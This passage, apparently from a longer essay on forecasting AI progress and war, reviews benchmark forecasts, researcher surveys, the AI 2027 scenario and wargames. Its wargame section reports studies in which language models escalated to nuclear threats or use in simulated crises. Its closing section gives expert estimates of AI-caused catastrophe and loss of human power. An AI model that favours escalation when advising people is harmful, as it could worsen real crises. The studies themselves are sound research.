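| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
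| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Yet over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because experts on climate technology had been too optimistic. These experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate elsewhere. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

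The writer Benjamin Todd found the same pattern when he scored 18 months of more recent forecasts, including his own. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

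| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

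Todd had been more bullish than most on both benchmarks. He gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to its older, slower pace. He also thought of gains in percentage points rather than proportionally. If a score has just doubled from 2 to 4 percent, adding 2 points per period gives 10 percent after three more periods, while doubling each period gives 32 percent.

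A survey about AI progress in 2025 produced better forecasts. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, participants were also fairly close on most other benchmarks, though they expected 62 percent on a cybersecurity test where AI reached 82. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, expecting 88 percent when the best score was 81. Forecasters can therefore avoid a bias towards slow progress, at least over a single year on a benchmark with a known starting score.

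Few forecasters expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics as soon as it did. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. As late as the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that it would happen that year, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

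Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail for AI, though he notes that some experts see no special problem. The failures are less independent than they look, because mathematics and programming scores and AI companies' revenue all depend on the general pace of progress. One wrong belief about that pace can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once.

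### What AI researchers expected

The 2024 survey is part of a series that began in 2016 under the researcher Katja Grace. The best-known round, from 2023, had 2,778 participants. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half also saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. This speedup is close to the first premise of the argument about lasting conflict.

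In 2016 the 50 percent date was 2061. It moved to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If researchers had taken full account of the evidence each time, each revision should have been about as likely to move the date later as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction suggest but don't prove that they adjusted too slowly.

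The answers depend heavily on wording. In the 2024 round, researchers asked about automating every occupation gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do it by 2098, 56 years later than the date for automating every task. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few staff of the leading AI companies, because Grace's team drew names from conferences where those companies now publish less.

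In 2016 the researchers also predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those predictions with events up to 2023, before the large errors, and judged them about right overall.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month. In it, AI agents take over coding and then AI research, and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. Meanwhile, China merges its leading AI projects to catch up with the United States.

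In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on measurable quantities had reached about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. A later regrade, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), put it at 70 to 90 percent. If the pace stayed at 75 percent, an AI that a leading company valued more than all its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027.

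Even this aggressive scenario was too slow in some respects. Its leading company had annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion. The scenario was too fast on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast for mid-2025 was 85 percent and the actual score was 74.5 percent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also think they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when the story began.

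The forecasters graded their own predictions, and averaging the same 2025 results differently gives a pace of 75 to 84 percent instead of about 65 percent. Still, few other forecasts from early 2025 were both as specific and as accurate. The acceleration at Anthropic surprised even the staff of METR, who study such trends.

The scenario did worse on politics. In it, China centralises its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but at the end of that year DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing with each other. According to the regrade, the scenario's biggest error was about public attention to AI, since the survey used to measure it had shown no increase.

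### Why politics is harder to forecast

Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts were also more accurate about the technology than about its social effects. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Cleo Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) compares with events. He correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots, then systems that write out their reasoning, and then agents. His estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was also close. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into ideological blocs, and chatbots that changed many people's political views, and none of these happened on the scale he predicted.

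One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but there is a reason to expect technical trends to be easier to forecast than political decisions. Computing power and benchmark scores often follow smooth curves for years, so a forecaster who extends the curve will usually be roughly right. Forecasters have no such curve to extend for China's decision on whether to merge its AI companies, which depends on the beliefs of a few officials who may change their minds in a week.

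In Nardo's examples, forecasters who were wrong about politics mostly expected too much change, whereas most errors about capabilities came from expecting too little. Todd likewise notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. But governments can also act suddenly. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, experts gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2028. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it was close to what the experts had thought unlikely.

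The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied political forecasts since the 1980s. According to Tim Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock began because respected analysts disagreed so deeply about the Cold War that he wondered what "expert" meant. He collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). About 15 percent of the events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not. Experts who drew on many ideas forecast more accurately than those who explained everything with one big theory.

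In later contests, Tetlock and his colleagues found people who did much better. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is a large improvement, but the fourth premise concerns decades.

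Evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Tetlock's team then recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but it would have disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out. A forecaster's reputation over 25 years can therefore depend on whether a single event happened.

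### War

The best systems for forecasting armed conflict rely on its tendency to continue where it already exists. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run one such system, ViEWS, which forecasts monthly deaths in fighting, by country and for smaller areas, up to three years ahead. It combines many statistical models, which use data on past violence, politics and the economy.

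Escalation is harder to predict than continued fighting. In 2020 the ViEWS team held a contest to forecast changes in the level of violence across Africa over the following months. A combination of the entries did better than the average single entry, just as combining forecasts had helped in the Institute's tournament. If human armies fought a long conflict over AI, a system like this might help predict where the fighting would continue. It could be of little help in predicting whether a conflict would start between the United States and China, which have not fought each other since 1953.

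Forecasters can do little more to predict wars between major powers than count how often they have happened. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether the relative peace since 1945 shows that large wars have become less likely. Using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, he built models in which the underlying risk of war never changed. The models often produced quiet periods as long as the one after 1945, as well as violent ones like the decades before it. Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend.

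A simpler calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose wars between great powers break out at random, on average once every 40 years. The chance of having none in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is then about 13 percent, which is too high to rule out luck. That chance would fall below 5 percent, the usual threshold, only after 120 years without such a war.

Clauset did not show that the peace is due to luck. Nuclear weapons, trade or democracy may have made war less likely, but the record is too short to confirm it. He also looked only at the past, and AI might raise or lower the risk.

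The same scarcity makes it hard to tell good forecasters of war from bad ones. If one person puts the risk of a great-power war at 1 percent a year and another at 3 percent, ten years without one are only about 1.2 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Fifty years without one are still less than 3 times as likely. Two people who disagreed that much about a benchmark could find out whose forecast was better within a year or two.

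### Wargames and simulated crises

Researchers sometimes use wargames to study situations with few historical precedents. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies while AI advances over several simulated years. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of running 43 of these games. They reported that races between players were often destabilising, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and players often made international agreements that proved fragile.

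Wargames can reveal problems that planners have missed. They can't measure how often those problems would occur, because the designers decide how fast AI improves, what each player can do and where the story begins. Players also know that nobody will die. Even so, Reid Pauly (2018) found that officials and experts in American Cold War wargames were reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

Language models have escalated more readily in simulations. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five older models, including GPT-4, play eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in a few runs they used nuclear weapons.

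Kenneth Payne of King's College London tried the same idea with newer systems. In his *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. According to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026), they played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, over matters such as disputed borders, scarce resources and regime survival. Each turn, the models could choose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne found that threats led the other side to escalate more often than to give way.

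Accounts of the most quoted result differ. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the result as threats of nuclear strikes, while Tech Newsday reports that a model used at least one tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of games. The difference matters because governments have threatened nuclear strikes many times but carried them out in only one war.

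Nuclear escalation occurred in 20 of Payne's 21 games, but every game began in a severe crisis. The chance of nuclear war also depends on how often such crises arise, which the games did not measure. If one arose in 2 percent of years and human leaders behaved exactly like the models, nuclear escalation would occur in about 1.9 percent of years. Human leaders would probably behave differently. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional US-China crisis to language models and to more than a hundred national security experts. The two groups broadly agreed, but differed significantly in the individual actions they chose.

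The simulations reveal more about the models themselves, which may matter as governments come to rely on them for advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he notes that AI already helps shape human strategists' discussions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and risk. An adviser that seldom suggested backing down could make a crisis worse even if people made every decision.

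### Probabilities if AI progress is fast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of what would happen if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030. By then, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow case, but matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work in the rapid case. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

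| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are not probabilities of war over AI. A nuclear war that began because one government feared another's AI might not count as directly caused by AI, and years of sabotage that killed few people would not count. The median expert gave a 15 percent chance, in the rapid case, of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause by 2100, which would include such a war. Subtracting the median for catastrophes directly caused by AI from this one does not give the risk of war.

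The panel's closest forecast to a political takeover is the chance that more large economies become authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight will have joined them by 2040. The forecast covers a slow decline of democracy as well as a coup, so it is broader than a seizure of power with AI.

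Grace's series covers takeover by AI more directly, though its question doesn't assume fast progress. In the 2024 round, researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the average was 18.3 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute also studied why such estimates vary so much. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk and had them look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

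Past accuracy has not shown which group to believe about long-term risk. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of that risk. AI experts predicted benchmarks better and gave higher estimates of danger, but predicting a test score three years ahead may take different skills from judging whether governments would keep control of much stronger systems. More questions resolve in 2030, when the link between accuracy and views of risk can be tested again.

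The panel's experts thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, which could plausibly increase the danger. But a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer rivalry between states, and differences like that could explain part of the gap between the table's columns.

AI systems may eventually produce better estimates. They took three of the top five places in a major forecasting contest in September 2026, and the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best ones now match superforecasters on its own test. But Alexander writes that when the Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The Institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to see whether AI can predict the effect of a single change, because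 they can go back to a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times from there. A real crisis can't be rerun, so even an AI that did well in the game might be wrong about what would have prevented a war.
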